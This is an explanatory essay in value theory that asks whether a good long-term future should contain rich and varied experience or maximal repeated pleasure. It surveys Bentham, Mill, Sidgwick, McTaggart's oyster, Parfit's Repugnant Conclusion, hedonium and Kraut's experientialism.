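# Whether a good future must preserve rich and varied experience or maximise reward

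## What the question is and the terms it needs

Value theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what is good and how good it is. One of its oldest disputes is about pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes the exchange in Plato's *Philebus*, where Philebus argues that pleasure is the highest good and Socrates answers that pleasure is better when combined with intelligence. A modern version concerns the long-term future. A civilisation with enough technology might be able to produce as much pleasure as it liked. Its members could then repeat the most efficient pleasant experience over and over, or they could spend some of their resources on art, discovery, culture and many kinds of life, even if these yielded less pleasure. Philosophers disagree about which future would be better and why.

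In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares Shakespeare with a cup of tea. He suggests one might hold that a few decades of study would permanently exhaust the "interestingness" a person can draw from the plays. Interestingness here means the value of novelty, complexity and significance in a life, whether or not anyone feels bored. Tea gives no comparable flash of insight, but its value renews. The 162,330th cup, drunk on a 200th birthday, "may not be less valuable than the one you had a century ...". The passage appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*.

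Drinking tea is a simple pleasure, which needs little understanding or novelty. Coming to understand a great play is a rich experience, with much structure, meaning or discovery. Bostrom's contrast between them doesn't settle which a good future should contain. Someone who accepts it might conclude that a very long life should be filled with tea, while someone else might conclude that people should alter their minds until they can enjoy works far beyond Shakespeare, a possibility Bostrom also considers.

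Bostrom sets all this in what he calls a "solved world", where technology has advanced about as far as it can, machines do practical work better than people do, and people can redesign their own bodies and minds. He calls the result "post-instrumental", because human effort, paid or unpaid, no longer serves any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, cites two of Bostrom's examples: tiny robots could condition a body while its owner sleeps, and brain editing could install a skill without any study. A solved world still wouldn't satisfy every wish. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom pointed out that two billionaires can't both own the biggest yacht, however much the economy grows.

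The question becomes pressing in such a world because the usual reasons for a varied life no longer apply. At present, a society that gave up learning would soon be poorer and sicker, so a person who cares only about pleasure and a person who loves knowledge for itself can both support schools. Once machines supply every practical benefit, the two disagree. Anyone who still wants people to read, explore or climb mountains has to explain what is good about these activities apart from their results. Preventing boredom isn't enough of a reason, since the same technology could remove the feeling. Astral Codex Ten raises the worry that people in a solved world could feel happy and full of meaning while their feelings were somehow mistaken. Hammerton quotes Bostrom's reason for imagining such a world, which is that it works as a "philosophical particle accelerator" because extreme conditions make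 it easier to see what human values consist of.

### The basic terms

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. It differs from a theory of what one ought to do. A person might agree that the world is better if a surgeon kills one patient to save five than if the five die, and still hold that the surgeon must not kill. Similarly, someone could believe that a universe of endlessly repeated bliss would be the best outcome, but that nobody has the right to impose it on others.

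Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, not for what it leads to. Money is the standard contrast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) explains that money is good because it leads to other good things. Those may also be good only for what they lead to, but many philosophers argue that the chain has to stop at something with final value. Many writers use "intrinsic value" for the same idea. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) discusses a reason to keep the terms apart: intrinsic value, strictly speaking, depends only on a thing's internal properties, whereas a thing has final value if it is valuable as an end, whatever the source of that value. For example, a page in Shakespeare's handwriting and an atom-for-atom facsimile have the same internal properties, yet a person might value the original as an end because of its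 history. The distinction matters for any dispute about copies, because being the first or only one of a kind is not an internal property.

Hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only final good and suffering the only final bad. For a hedonist, learning Portuguese is good only to the extent that it brings someone pleasure or spares someone suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes this claim about what matters from psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure and pain move people to act. A hedonist in the first sense can accept that people pursue fame and revenge even when doing so makes them much less happy.

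Pluralism is the view that several things besides pleasure, such as knowledge, beauty or friendship, have final value. Imagine two astronomers whose lives contain the same pleasures in the same amounts. One discovered how stars form, and the other spent forty years on a theory that is entirely false. A pluralist who counts knowledge among the things with final value can judge the first life better, other things equal, even if nobody ever finds out that the theory is false. William Frankena's list of such things, one of the longest, includes "adventure and novelty" along with truth, love and freedom.

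Welfare is how well a life or an experience goes for the one who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the idea with a Vermeer painting. The painting's serenity is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good *for* the painting. It may be good for a visitor who looks at it, and then it adds to that visitor's welfare. Hedonists hold that welfare consists of pleasure minus suffering. Others also include friendship or achievement.

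The total view is the axiology that ranks worlds by the sum of welfare in them. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, writes this sum as the number of people multiplied by their average welfare. Ten people at level 5 make a total of 50, and four people at level 12 make 48, so the total view ranks the world of ten as better, although its average is less than half as high. The sum needs a zero point, which philosophers usually put at the level where a life starts to be worth living. The total view leaves open what welfare is. A hedonist can use it to add up pleasures, and someone who thinks that welfare consists of wisdom and friendship can use it too, and might then favour a universe of identical wise and friendly lives.

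### Reward, pleasure and value

An optimiser is any system that searches for ways to increase a numerical score, and reward, in the technical sense, is that score. Reward in this sense need not be pleasant or good, though the word suggests that it is.

In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom uses golf as an example of a goal that people make up, since players try to get a ball into eighteen holes using only an inconvenient club. In a hypothetical case, a golf club lets an optimiser run its course, and the optimiser's reward rises as the number of strokes on a member's card falls. The optimiser moves every tee to within an inch of the hole. Ruth, a member, goes round in eighteen taps, which earns the highest possible reward, but she is very bored. The next day the club puts the tees back and Ruth takes a drug that makes her blissful for four hours. She needs 150 strokes, so the reward is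 much lower even though her pleasure is much greater. On the third day she plays in sleet with her brother, who is dying and wanted one last game. Her card is poor and she enjoys almost none of it, but many people would choose that round as the most worth having of the three.

A hedonist would dispute the example of the third day, or would look for the pleasure elsewhere, perhaps in the brother's afternoon or in Ruth's later memories. Everyone can accept that reward and pleasure differ, but hedonists and pluralists disagree about whether value and pleasure can differ in this way. Even hedonists need separate words for value and pleasure, because the value of an outcome depends on all the pleasure and suffering in it. If the drug caused a month of misery, the blissful round made things worse even by a hedonist's standard.

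### Four questions that people run together

When somebody objects to a future of repeated bliss, the objection could rest on any of four different thoughts:

- that something besides pleasure counts as good
- that some experiences are better in kind than others
- that variety matters in itself
- that what already exists has a claim to be kept

A person can accept one of these and reject the rest. Hedonists and pluralists disagree about whether anything besides pleasure counts. Bostrom's remarks in the interview show how many views are possible between these two positions. He says that raw pleasure might turn out to be the most important single thing, then adds what he calls "experience texture", meaning the beauty, truth or goodness that a person takes pleasure in, and then activities.

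Whether some experiences are better in kind is a separate question, because a philosopher can say yes while trying to remain a hedonist. John Stuart Mill held that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is by nature more valuable than any amount of basic animal pleasure, though critics doubt that this is still hedonism. A pluralist can deny that any good outranks another in this way, and hold that enough cups of tea would make up for the loss of a play.

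Variety raises a question about how good things add up across a whole world. It is useful because people who try different things learn more, and it gives people who are unsure about what is valuable a way to hedge. The dispute is over whether variety would still matter without those benefits. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill, answers that it would, because near-copies of an experience add less and less value. Someone could accept this and still believe that pleasure is all that makes any single experience good. Someone else could believe that knowledge and love are good in themselves and still count every copy of a wise and loving life in full. The essay *The reified referent* gives the opposing reply that a change can't make a world better if no individual gains from it.

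The claim of existing things is distinct from the value of variety, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a future society replaced every present language, species and religion with a newly designed one, equally rich and equally different from its neighbours. Variety would be unchanged, but many people would still feel that something had gone wrong, and some philosophers find intrinsic value in particular species and untouched wildernesses. Bostrom includes honouring ancestors and upholding traditions among what he calls "quiet values", which more urgent needs drown out at present. He adds that some traditions survive only if people, rather than robots, perform the rituals. A hedonist might also object to replacing present people with happier successors if she agrees with Jan Narveson, whom Greaves quotes as being "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".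 On the other side, Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a review of Bostrom's book, suggests that some of his critics are defending values that are mostly adaptations to recent conditions, and that culture is still far from any form stable enough to satisfy most people.

### Why digital minds sharpen the choice

Until now, no society has had to choose cleanly between variety and welfare. Forethought observes that when institutions have enforced uniformity, they have tended to reduce welfare too. People who cared about either therefore had reason to object. Digital minds, meaning conscious minds that run on computers, could change that, though whether they are possible remains an open question. If they are, their makers could search many designs for those that produce the most welfare from a given amount of energy and hardware, then run the best one in enormous numbers. Shulman and Bostrom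 (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that mass-produced minds could draw vast collective benefits from relatively few resources, which might give them superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. The *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* calls minds that are much better than humans at turning resources into well-being "super-beneficiaries".

The search could lead to a monoculture, a world made almost wholly of copies of one life or experience. Suppose there are one million units of energy to spend on two designs, one of which yields 5 units of welfare per unit of energy and the other 4.9. An even split produces 4.95 million units of welfare, while spending everything on the first design produces 5 million. On the total view, each extra copy of a design adds as much value as the last, so an advantage of about two per cent is enough to shut out the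 second design completely, even if it is a mind that understands Shakespeare better than any human reader. If the designers care only about pleasure, the result is hedonium, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources.

Exact copying can isolate the question of whether repeating an experience adds as much good to the world as having it the first time. Two people drinking tea never have quite the same experience, and neither does one person on two mornings, so anyone who thinks the later cup is worth as much as the earlier one, or less, can point to some difference between them. But a computer could run the same digital process twice from the same starting state. If the process feels like anything, and if what it feels like depends only on the process, both runs feel exactly alike.

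## The view that only the amount of pleasure counts

If the two identical runs feel exactly alike, a quantitative hedonist would say that the second adds as much good to the world as the first, because both contain the same amount of pleasure. On this view, an experience is good in proportion to the pleasure in it, minus any suffering. The source of the pleasure makes no difference, and neither does how often somebody has felt it before.

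Jeremy Bentham devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* to measuring pleasures and pains. A pleasure counts for more if it is stronger, lasts longer, is more certain or will come sooner, if it leads to further pleasures rather than pains, and if more people share it. Bentham's list doesn't include how refined a pleasure is. In *The Rationale of Reward*, he wrote that, prejudice apart, push-pin, a simple children's game, is worth as much as music and poetry. John Stuart Mill later misquoted him as saying that push-pin is as good as poetry when both give the same quantity of pleasure. Mill's version states the theory more carefully, because a hedonist can agree that a lifetime of poetry gives some readers more pleasure than any game. Bentham's own point was partly about how many people enjoy each activity, since everyone can play push-pin but only a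 few people relish poetry.

Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, argued for a similar conclusion. He asked readers to separate knowledge, virtue and the like from the consciousness that accompanies them, and to judge what was left. Without the curiosity, the excitement and the sense of understanding, an astronomer's discovery is just a match between a belief and some distant stars. Sidgwick thought that nobody, on reflection, would want that for its own sake. Likewise, he held that it would be irrational to aim at producing beauty in nature that nobody could ever contemplate.

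His other argument was that people ordinarily praise learning and art roughly in proportion to the happiness they bring. A town that can afford either a rare-books room or a children's library, but not both, has to compare them, and it is hard to think of a better measure than how much each would improve people's experience of their lives.

Sidgwick saw that even if the ultimate good is what he called "Desirable Consciousness", it doesn't follow that the ultimate good is pleasure. Someone might desire the experience of understanding a proof even if it were no more pleasant than a warm bath. Valuing the parts of something separately can also mislead. A painting in a sealed vault may be worth nothing in itself, and a rapt stare at a blank wall may be worth very little, but a person's rapt attention to the painting could still be worth more than the stare.

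### Knowing that pleasure is good

Recent hedonists have tried to support the view by starting from how people know that anything is good. In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Sharon Rawlette imagines a scientist listing every quality in human experience. The scientist has written down the colours, sounds and smells, but two qualities remain, and the only accurate words for them are "good" and "bad". Rawlette concludes that people observe value directly whenever they feel pleasure or pain. On her account, being intrinsically good means feeling good.

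A well-known objection to equating "good" with "pleasant" is that "not all that is pleasant is good" makes sense, while "not all that is pleasant is pleasant" doesn't. If the two words meant the same, both sentences would be equally absurd. Rawlette replies that "good" has several senses. In her view, a torturer's pleasure is intrinsically as good as that of someone nursing an injured bird, if it feels as good, but a disposition to enjoy torture does so much harm that the pleasure isn't good all things considered. She thinks nobody could coherently assert that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way. She may be right, but this is a modest result. Most pluralists already accept that pleasure is good for people, as Pummer (2017) points out, but deny that it is the only thing that is.

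Neil Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, tries to show that only pleasure is good. He begins with the reliability of the mental processes that produce beliefs. If 954 of the 1,000 beliefs a process has produced are true, someone who knows nothing else about one of them should give it a 95.4 per cent chance of being true. Introspection is highly reliable by this standard. Just as people can tell by introspection that their experience of seeing a lemon is bright, they can tell that pleasure is good. Sinhababu compares extending introspection to moral beliefs with Galileo's turning a telescope from ships and towers to Jupiter.

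In *The epistemic argument for hedonism* (2024), Sinhababu then argues that every source of moral belief other than introspection is unreliable. Cultures have disagreed about slavery, sex, the treatment of animals and even genocide, and where they contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. He gives the example of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with the suitors, and Homer's audience could take this as part of a happy ending. He also doubts moral beliefs shaped by evolution, because it favoured beliefs that helped people survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. Introspection avoids this problem because creatures that could tell what they were experiencing had a practical advantage. He concludes that once a person discards the beliefs that came from unreliable sources, only the belief that pleasure is good remains.

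Joe Carlsmith's *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022) rejects arguments of this type with a dilemma. If the goodness of pleasure is something beyond the feeling, noticing the feeling doesn't explain how anyone detects the goodness. If the goodness is the feeling, having the feeling doesn't establish that the two are identical. A person can know how a hot bath feels without knowing that "good" refers to that feeling.

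Another difficulty is that introspection, as Sinhababu agrees, yields no beliefs about anything beyond experience. It couldn't detect the value of true knowledge or of a varied world even if they had any, so its failure to find such value doesn't show that there is none. Sinhababu's wording allows for this, since he calls pleasure "probably" the only good thing, and in the 2024 paper he recommends doubting other moral facts, which is weaker than denying them.

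Sinhababu's direct argument is also about single experiences. He reasons that if another person has an experience exactly like his, it has the same intrinsic properties and so is just as good. By this reasoning, each of a thousand identical pleasures is equally good on its own. A hedonist who concludes that the thousand together are a thousand times as good as one must also assume that pleasures fit on a single scale and that their values add up.

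Hedonists have some evidence that different pleasures and displeasures can be compared on one scale. Rawlette cites research by Michel Cabanac and others in which people rated bodily and mental pleasures and displeasures on a common scale, and then tended to make the choices with the highest total rating. Ole Martin Moen defends the idea philosophically in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, treating pleasure and pain as opposite sides of one dimension along which experiences vary. Adding values across enormous numbers of experiences needs separate support, because nobody has compared a trillion pleasures with one.

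### McTaggart's oyster

In *The Nature of Existence*, the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a rich human life with an oyster-like one that has very little consciousness and only a slight excess of pleasure over pain. As Kraut (2017) summarises the result in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, if we add up pleasure over time, a long enough oyster-like life is better than the human life, however wonderful the human life is.

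Suppose the human life lasts a million years and contains 1,000 units of value a year, for a total of a billion units. The oyster-like life contains 0.001 units a year, so after a million years it has reached only 1,000 units, which the human life reached in its first year. But the oyster-like life continues, and after a trillion years it also has a billion units. From then on it is ahead, and after a billion billion years it has contained a million times as much value as the human life.

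McTaggart knew that many people would choose the million brilliant years over "any length of an oyster-like life". According to Broad's *Examination of McTaggart's Philosophy* (1938), he thought they would be mistaken for two reasons. People can easily picture the difference in quality between the two lives, but hardly anyone can picture the difference between a million years and a trillion. They also give too little weight to the very remote future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John M. E. McTaggart* reports that he applied the same reasoning to populations, accepting that a universe with millions of lives barely worth living might be better than one with far fewer, spectacularly good lives. He expected some moralists to find this repugnant and saw no reason to think them right.

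McTaggart wasn't a hedonist, since he counted knowledge, virtue and above all love as good in themselves. The oyster is therefore a problem for anyone who lets value build up over time without limit, whatever they think value consists of. It is hardest for hedonists because they can't say that a human life contains a good the oyster's life lacks. The only advantage they can claim for the human life is more pleasure per year, which is already part of the example.

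Broad thought McTaggart had drawn his conclusion too quickly. McTaggart found it self-evident that, other things equal, a good state is better the longer it lasts. Broad agreed, but noted that this principle compares states that differ only in length, whereas the oyster and the human also differ in intensity. He also pointed out that each extra year could add value, but less than the year before. One of his formulas for this is V × t ÷ (t + b), where t is the time so far, V is a ceiling that the total approaches but never reaches, and b is the time the total takes to reach half of V.

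For the oyster, let V be 1,000 units and b a million years. Its life at first gains about 0.001 units a year, just as before. After a million years it has 500 units, and after a trillion it still has just under 1,000. If the human life follows the same formula with a ceiling of a billion, it has 500 million units when it ends, far more than the oyster can ever reach.

A strict quantitative hedonist can't accept this reply. In the example, the oyster's pleasure is stipulated to stay as strong as ever, and if only the amount of pleasure counts, equally pleasant years are equally good. Broad's other reply doesn't help a hedonist either. He compared a human life to an opera and the oyster's to one note on a tin whistle, and he doubted that a billion years of the note could make up for fifty years of the opera. He meant that a pattern over time can have value of its own, but a hedonist values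 the pattern only for the pleasure it gives somebody.

Kraut also considers the suggestion that the oyster has no idea of tomorrow and so can't care about its future pleasures. It would then have a good now and another good later, but never more good over time. This seems unconvincing, because a newborn baby has no idea of tomorrow either, yet two days of colic are worse for it than one. Kraut himself prefers to rank some goods above any amount of others, an idea also found in Mill and, more recently, Roger Crisp.

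### From adding pleasure to repeating it

McTaggart compared two lives without considering the resources each would need. A civilisation planning its future would have to consider them, because its energy and matter are limited.

Suppose a future civilisation has R units of resources to divide among many designs for pleasant experiences. The first design gets r₁ units and yields e₁ pleasure per unit, the second gets r₂ and yields e₂, and so on. If value adds up, the whole future is worth r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + …. Let E be the highest yield of any design. Replacing every e with E can't lower the sum, and because the r's add up to R, the new sum is R × E. So no plan can be worth more than R × E, and spending everything on the best design achieves exactly that. Unless two designs tie for the highest yield, any variety makes the future worse.

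The proof leaves open whether the best design is simple or complex. If the greatest pleasures need a long build-up, the most efficient experience might be a whole opera or an entire life, with a childhood and several careers. The plan would then be to make identical copies of that life, each with plenty of variety inside it. The best experience also need not be faint, like the oyster's pleasure. In McTaggart's example, as calculated above, the human life yields a million times as much value per year, so with fixed resources the oyster's life produces more value only if a year of it takes less than a millionth of the resources to run.

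A hedonist should also support research for a while. If using one per cent of all resources for research raised the yield of the rest by two per cent, total pleasure would be 0.99 × 1.02, or 1.0098 times what it would have been without research. A hedonist should also put resources into repairs and defence, and perhaps into different designs for different kinds of hardware. But these are all means to more pleasure, so research should stop once continuing it would lose more pleasure than it could gain.

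Anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject one of the assumptions. The civilisation's resources might not be interchangeable, since the energy near a star could suit one design and the cold of deep space another, but the civilisation would then repeat a handful of experiences instead of one. A pluralist would object that the e's count only pleasure. An advocate of variety would object to the first line of the proof, which treats the value of the whole as the sum of the values of its parts.

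### Pleasure per joule

According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the term "hedonium" for this repeated experience in Reflective Disequilibrium's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient* (2012), a blog post on what hedonistic utilitarians should expect from the future. The post describes hedonium as advanced computing hardware set up to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" as the same hardware set up to produce the most pain. The Sun puts out many orders of magnitude more energy than life on Earth uses, and most of the energy that life uses doesn't go into nervous systems. If a civilisation that spread through the galaxy put even a modest share of its resources into hedonium or dolorium, the pleasures and pains of ordinary humans and animals would make up very little of the total.

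A hedonist could therefore estimate the value of such a future by multiplying the expected amount of hedonium by H, the pleasure it yields per joule, and subtracting the expected amount of dolorium multiplied by D, the pain it yields per joule. Shulman argues that we should assume H and D are equal unless there is evidence otherwise. If a feeling has to be available to reflection, memory and decision-making to count, pleasure and pain make similar demands on the hardware.

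In ordinary life, the worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures, which Shulman attributes to evolution. A fatal injury prevents an animal from having any more offspring, while a single sex act brings only a small reproductive gain, so the pain of the injury may well exceed the pleasure of orgasm. An engineer who builds hedonium is free of this evolutionary constraint and can make pleasure as intense as possible.

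A reader replied in the comments that a body can be damaged in far more ways than it can be healthy, and that intense pain is easy to induce while pleasure is hard. Shulman answered that these facts, too, reflect what evolution attached pain and pleasure to, and need not apply to artificial minds. Knutsson (2017), in a longer response, accepts that designers could create beings with more intense pleasure and pain than any human feels, but disputes the claims about energy efficiency and symmetry. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* suggests that pleasure may have a ceiling. If people mainly want to be rid of bothersome needs, there may be nothing better than perfect contentment, and so no pleasure to match the worst suffering.

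The ratio of H to D can determine whether a future is good overall. Suppose a future contains 51 units of hedonium and 49 of dolorium. If H and D are both 1, the total is +2, which is slightly good. If dolorium yields ten times as much pain per joule as hedonium yields pleasure, the total is −439. Nobody has built either substance, so equality is only a starting assumption. The ratio doesn't affect which pleasant design is the most efficient, though. Someone who thinks that pain takes little energy to produce has a reason to worry about whether a large future will be good at all, but that worry doesn't support preferring a varied heaven to a uniform one.

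### Gradients of bliss

Some people who put feeling at the centre of ethics do not want hedonium. The British philosopher David Pearce argued in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He hopes for "gradients of bliss", in which minds still feel better at some times than at others, so that their feelings can guide them, but even the worst moments are better than today's best. People would still learn, love and make things, and they could live in many different ways.

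Such minds may not be possible. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* offers several speculative ideas about why animals have both kinds of feeling, but leaves the question open. If such minds are possible, a quantitative hedonist still has to count the pleasure lost to the gradients. Suppose a mind moves between 70 and 100 on some scale of pleasure and averages 85, while a mind fixed at 100 needs the same resources. The gradients lose 15 points on average, and they have to make up for this by making the mind better at avoiding danger, repairing itself or helping others. In a world where machines do all that, the gradients may not make up for any of the loss.

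Pearce can resist this because he describes himself as a negative utilitarian, someone who gives priority to ending suffering over creating pleasure. Once nobody suffers, he isn't obliged to use every star to produce as much pleasure as possible. A classical hedonist still is, because classical hedonism counts a lost pleasure as a real loss.

Some hedonistic utilitarians openly accept hedonium, which they find no stranger than other conclusions they already accept. Rawlette, for example, grants that a very happy pig may well have a more intrinsically valuable life than a barely happy human. She attributes the contrary intuition to people's habit of favouring those most like themselves, which she says has also misled them about race and sex. Torbjörn Tännsjö, another hedonist, has argued that everyone ought to accept that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better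 than a smaller population of excellent ones.

### Whether the objection is only about boredom

Most people recoil from a future of uniform bliss. Hedonists often reply that these people are imagining how bored they would be. The scenario stipulates that the ten-thousandth identical afternoon feels exactly as good as the first, so anyone who pictures it going stale is imagining less pleasure than the scenario contains.

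The reply has some force, and Rawlette offers a more general version of it. People tend to judge a possible world by how imagining it makes them feel. But if hedonism is true, the world's value depends on the feelings of those who live in it, which may be nothing like the feelings of someone imagining it from outside. Hedonium could consist of a trillion separate minds, each of which has one glorious hour and no memory of any other. None of them ever repeats anything, so only the philosopher imagining them could get bored. Shulman adds that nobody has felt pleasures anywhere near as intense as hedonium would contain, so people probably have a poor sense of what they are turning down.

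Even so, some critics set boredom aside and still object. Kraut rejects the oyster's life even if its pleasure never fades and never loses any of its value. He also imagines a three-year-old who can use a machine to have any experience she wants, and who chooses two years of eating chocolate cake. When she comes out at five, she has never known anything better, so she chooses cake again. She is perfectly content, but Kraut thinks she is missing a great deal because her experience is so narrow. He doesn't blame the illusion, since he thinks a life of eating nothing but real cake would be just as poor.

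A hedonist can answer that the cake isn't the best pleasure available, and that the child would choose differently if she had tried friendship or music. That may explain some of the unease about her, since most adults believe that grown-up life offers greater pleasures. But Kraut would make the same judgment even if the cake gave her as much pleasure as anything could.

The hedonist has to claim that Kraut's judgment is mistaken, and McTaggart's point about large numbers is the best reason to think so. Kraut says he knows the oyster's life is worse because he has experienced both mild and great pleasures, but nobody has experienced a mild pleasure that lasts for thousands of years. This lack of experience also counts against the hedonist, who can't report from experience that a trillionth year of bliss is worth as much as the first.

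## The view that some experiences are better in kind

Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, agreed with Bentham that pleasure is the only thing desirable as an end. But he thought it absurd to judge pleasures by amount alone when people judge everything else by quality as well. He was answering critics such as Thomas Carlyle, who had called utilitarianism a "pig philosophy". Mill agreed that poetry usually gives more pleasure than push-pin, but he preferred the bolder reply that some pleasures are more valuable than others because of their kind.

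### Asking people who know both pleasures

Mill would judge which of two pleasures is better by asking people who have experienced both. The more desirable pleasure is the one that all or almost all of them decidedly prefer, regardless of any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it. He sets a harder test for superiority in quality. The judges must prefer the pleasure even though they know that more discontent comes with it, and they must refuse to give it up "for any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of". A woman who would rather see *Hamlet* tonight than drink a cup of tea gives very little evidence that plays are the higher pleasure, because the test requires her to refuse to give up plays for all the tea she could ever enjoy.

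Crisp (1997) points out that this test can't sort pleasures into two fixed classes, because a pleasure is only higher or lower relative to another. He would choose the taste of his favourite cappuccino over any amount of the pleasure of scratching an itch, but he wouldn't give up reading philosophy for any amount of the coffee. The coffee is therefore a higher pleasure than scratching and a lower one than philosophy.

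People who know both kinds of pleasure often choose the simpler one, as when a professor of literature comes home and watches a game show, and this is a problem for Mill's test. Mill replied that people easily lose the taste for higher pleasures when they lack the time or opportunity to indulge it, and that many who choose lower pleasures can no longer enjoy anything else. That may well be true of someone who works fourteen hours a day. But the same reply could let Mill dismiss anyone who prefers game shows to Shakespeare as no longer competent to judge, so that no one's choice could count against the test. He needs some way other than looking at people's choices to tell whether they can still enjoy Shakespeare.

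The professor's evening isn't strong evidence against Mill either, since she gives up one night's reading, not literature altogether. Hardly anyone faces the choice Mill describes. He also limits the test to amounts of pleasure that human nature can take in. Even if every judge agreed, their verdict would apply only to a human lifetime of tea, which is far shorter than the life of McTaggart's oyster.

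Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, thinks Mill never needed such an absolute ranking. Quality and quantity could be separate features that people trade off, as they do with wine. Someone might prefer one glass of a great Burgundy to a bottle of something ordinary, but prefer a case of good claret to either. This is a more believable account of how people choose. But if extra quantity always makes up for lower quality at a fixed rate, a long enough oyster life will still be better than any human life.

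### Haydn's life and the Century of Ecstasy

Crisp asks the reader to imagine being a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, win honour and success, travel, and die at 77. The angel also offers the life of an oyster whose only experience is a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

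The oyster's pleasure never fades, so by McTaggart's reasoning Bentham has to prefer a long enough oyster life to Haydn's. Crisp expects many people to reject this conclusion, because Haydn's experiences seem to put his life in a different category. The soul is choosing only for itself, so duty to others or gratitude for the symphonies can't be their reason.

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, first published in 1986, Derek Parfit (2004) describes a similar choice between two futures for one person. The Century of Ecstasy is a hundred more years of life of extremely high quality. The Drab Eternity lasts for ever and contains nothing bad, but its only good things are potatoes and Muzak, a bland background music. If values add up, the eternity must eventually be worth more. Parfit prefers the century and thinks it would be the better life. He quotes Sidgwick's claim that every comparison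 of the quality of pleasures must really be a comparison of quantity. He replies that this would be true only if the value of all pleasures lay on one scale, and he denies that it does.

Parfit's best-known case replaces the endless life with an enormous population. In this world, which he calls Z, people live on Muzak and potatoes. None of them suffers, and each life is barely worth living. McTaggart and Tännsjö accepted that enough such lives would be better than, say, ten billion excellent ones, a claim Parfit named the "Repugnant Conclusion".

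He thinks Z is repellent both because its people have lives barely worth living and because most of the best things in life have disappeared. To separate these reasons, he imagines a version of Z in which each person has one of the best experiences once in a lifetime, and everything else is Muzak and potatoes. He finds this version less repugnant, but still finds it hard to believe that it is better than the world with ten billion excellent lives. If he is right, people who recoil from Z are responding to the loss of art, love and discovery as well as pitying its inhabitants.

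*The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't*, a forum post, replies that people recoil because they fail to imagine Z properly, and may be picturing something like a medieval peasant's life. This is partly right. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) admits that his first description was too simple. Some people with only Muzak and potatoes would compose long poems in their heads, just as some political prisoners have made fairly good lives in solitary confinement. Others would find such an existence worse than nothing. He therefore asks readers to imagine much simpler beings, whose slight pleasures are like those of cows munching grass or lizards basking in the sun. He still finds it repugnant that the existence of enough such beings could be better than the existence of many people living the best human lives.

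### Richness as well as pleasure

Kraut explains how Haydn's life could be better in kind by pointing to what a person experiences besides pleasure. Like a hedonist, Kraut holds that welfare depends entirely on what experience is like from the inside, but he thinks pleasure is only one of the things that make experience good. He calls this view experientialism.

Kraut imagines a concertgoer who has read about an orchestra's unique sound and is excited to hear it. Someone then gives her the pleasure of the performance without any of the sound. He thinks she would be deeply disappointed, which suggests that she mostly wanted the sound itself. He compares pleasure to spice. Even if every good dinner needed some, it wouldn't follow that the spice alone made the dinner good.

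Kraut also describes what makes an experience rich. A man looking at a painting sees colours and shapes, wonders what the figures are doing, feels several emotions at once, doubts whether he has understood the artist, and decides to look from another angle. A person listening to music hears each moment in the light of what she remembers and expects. Frustration and sadness can make an experience richer, so a life at the highest steady level of pleasure might not be the richest one. The oyster has only a single bland sensation, however long it lives.

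A hedonist could answer that the disappointed concertgoer has lost pleasure, because disappointment is unpleasant. Kraut can avoid this by supposing that she never learns what she missed. Other people are then the ones who judge that she missed something good, and they have to decide whether they are detecting a loss or merely thinking about how they would feel.

Richness alone doesn't show that Haydn's life is better than an oyster life of any length, since a little richness might be worth only as much as a great deal of mild pleasure. So Kraut also relies on his claim that some goods are better than any amount of others. He compares the oyster to a student who writes many C papers and is still worse than one who writes fewer A papers. But this comparison works because we judge students by something like their average grade. If we judged lives that way, a second excellent century would add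 nothing to a life that already contained one, which few people would accept.

### Adjusting a pleasure for its object

The philosopher Fred Feldman tried to give worthy pleasures extra weight while remaining a hedonist. In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), he treats pleasure mainly as the attitude of being pleased about something, rather than as a sensation. On one version of his theory, a pleasure's value depends on both its amount and how much its object deserves to be enjoyed. Suppose two men each feel ten units of pleasure, one at a friend's recovery and the other at a rival's broken leg. If the recovery deserves a weight of 2 and the broken leg 0.1, the pleasures are worth 20 and 1.

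Whether this is still hedonism depends on what hedonists have to explain. Crisp uses "full hedonism" for the view that welfare consists only of pleasurable experiences and that being pleasurable is all that makes them good. Feldman can accept the first claim, because a recovery that pleases nobody adds nothing on his theory. The second is harder for him, because the two men's pleasures are equally great, so he has to explain their difference in value by what the pleasures are about.

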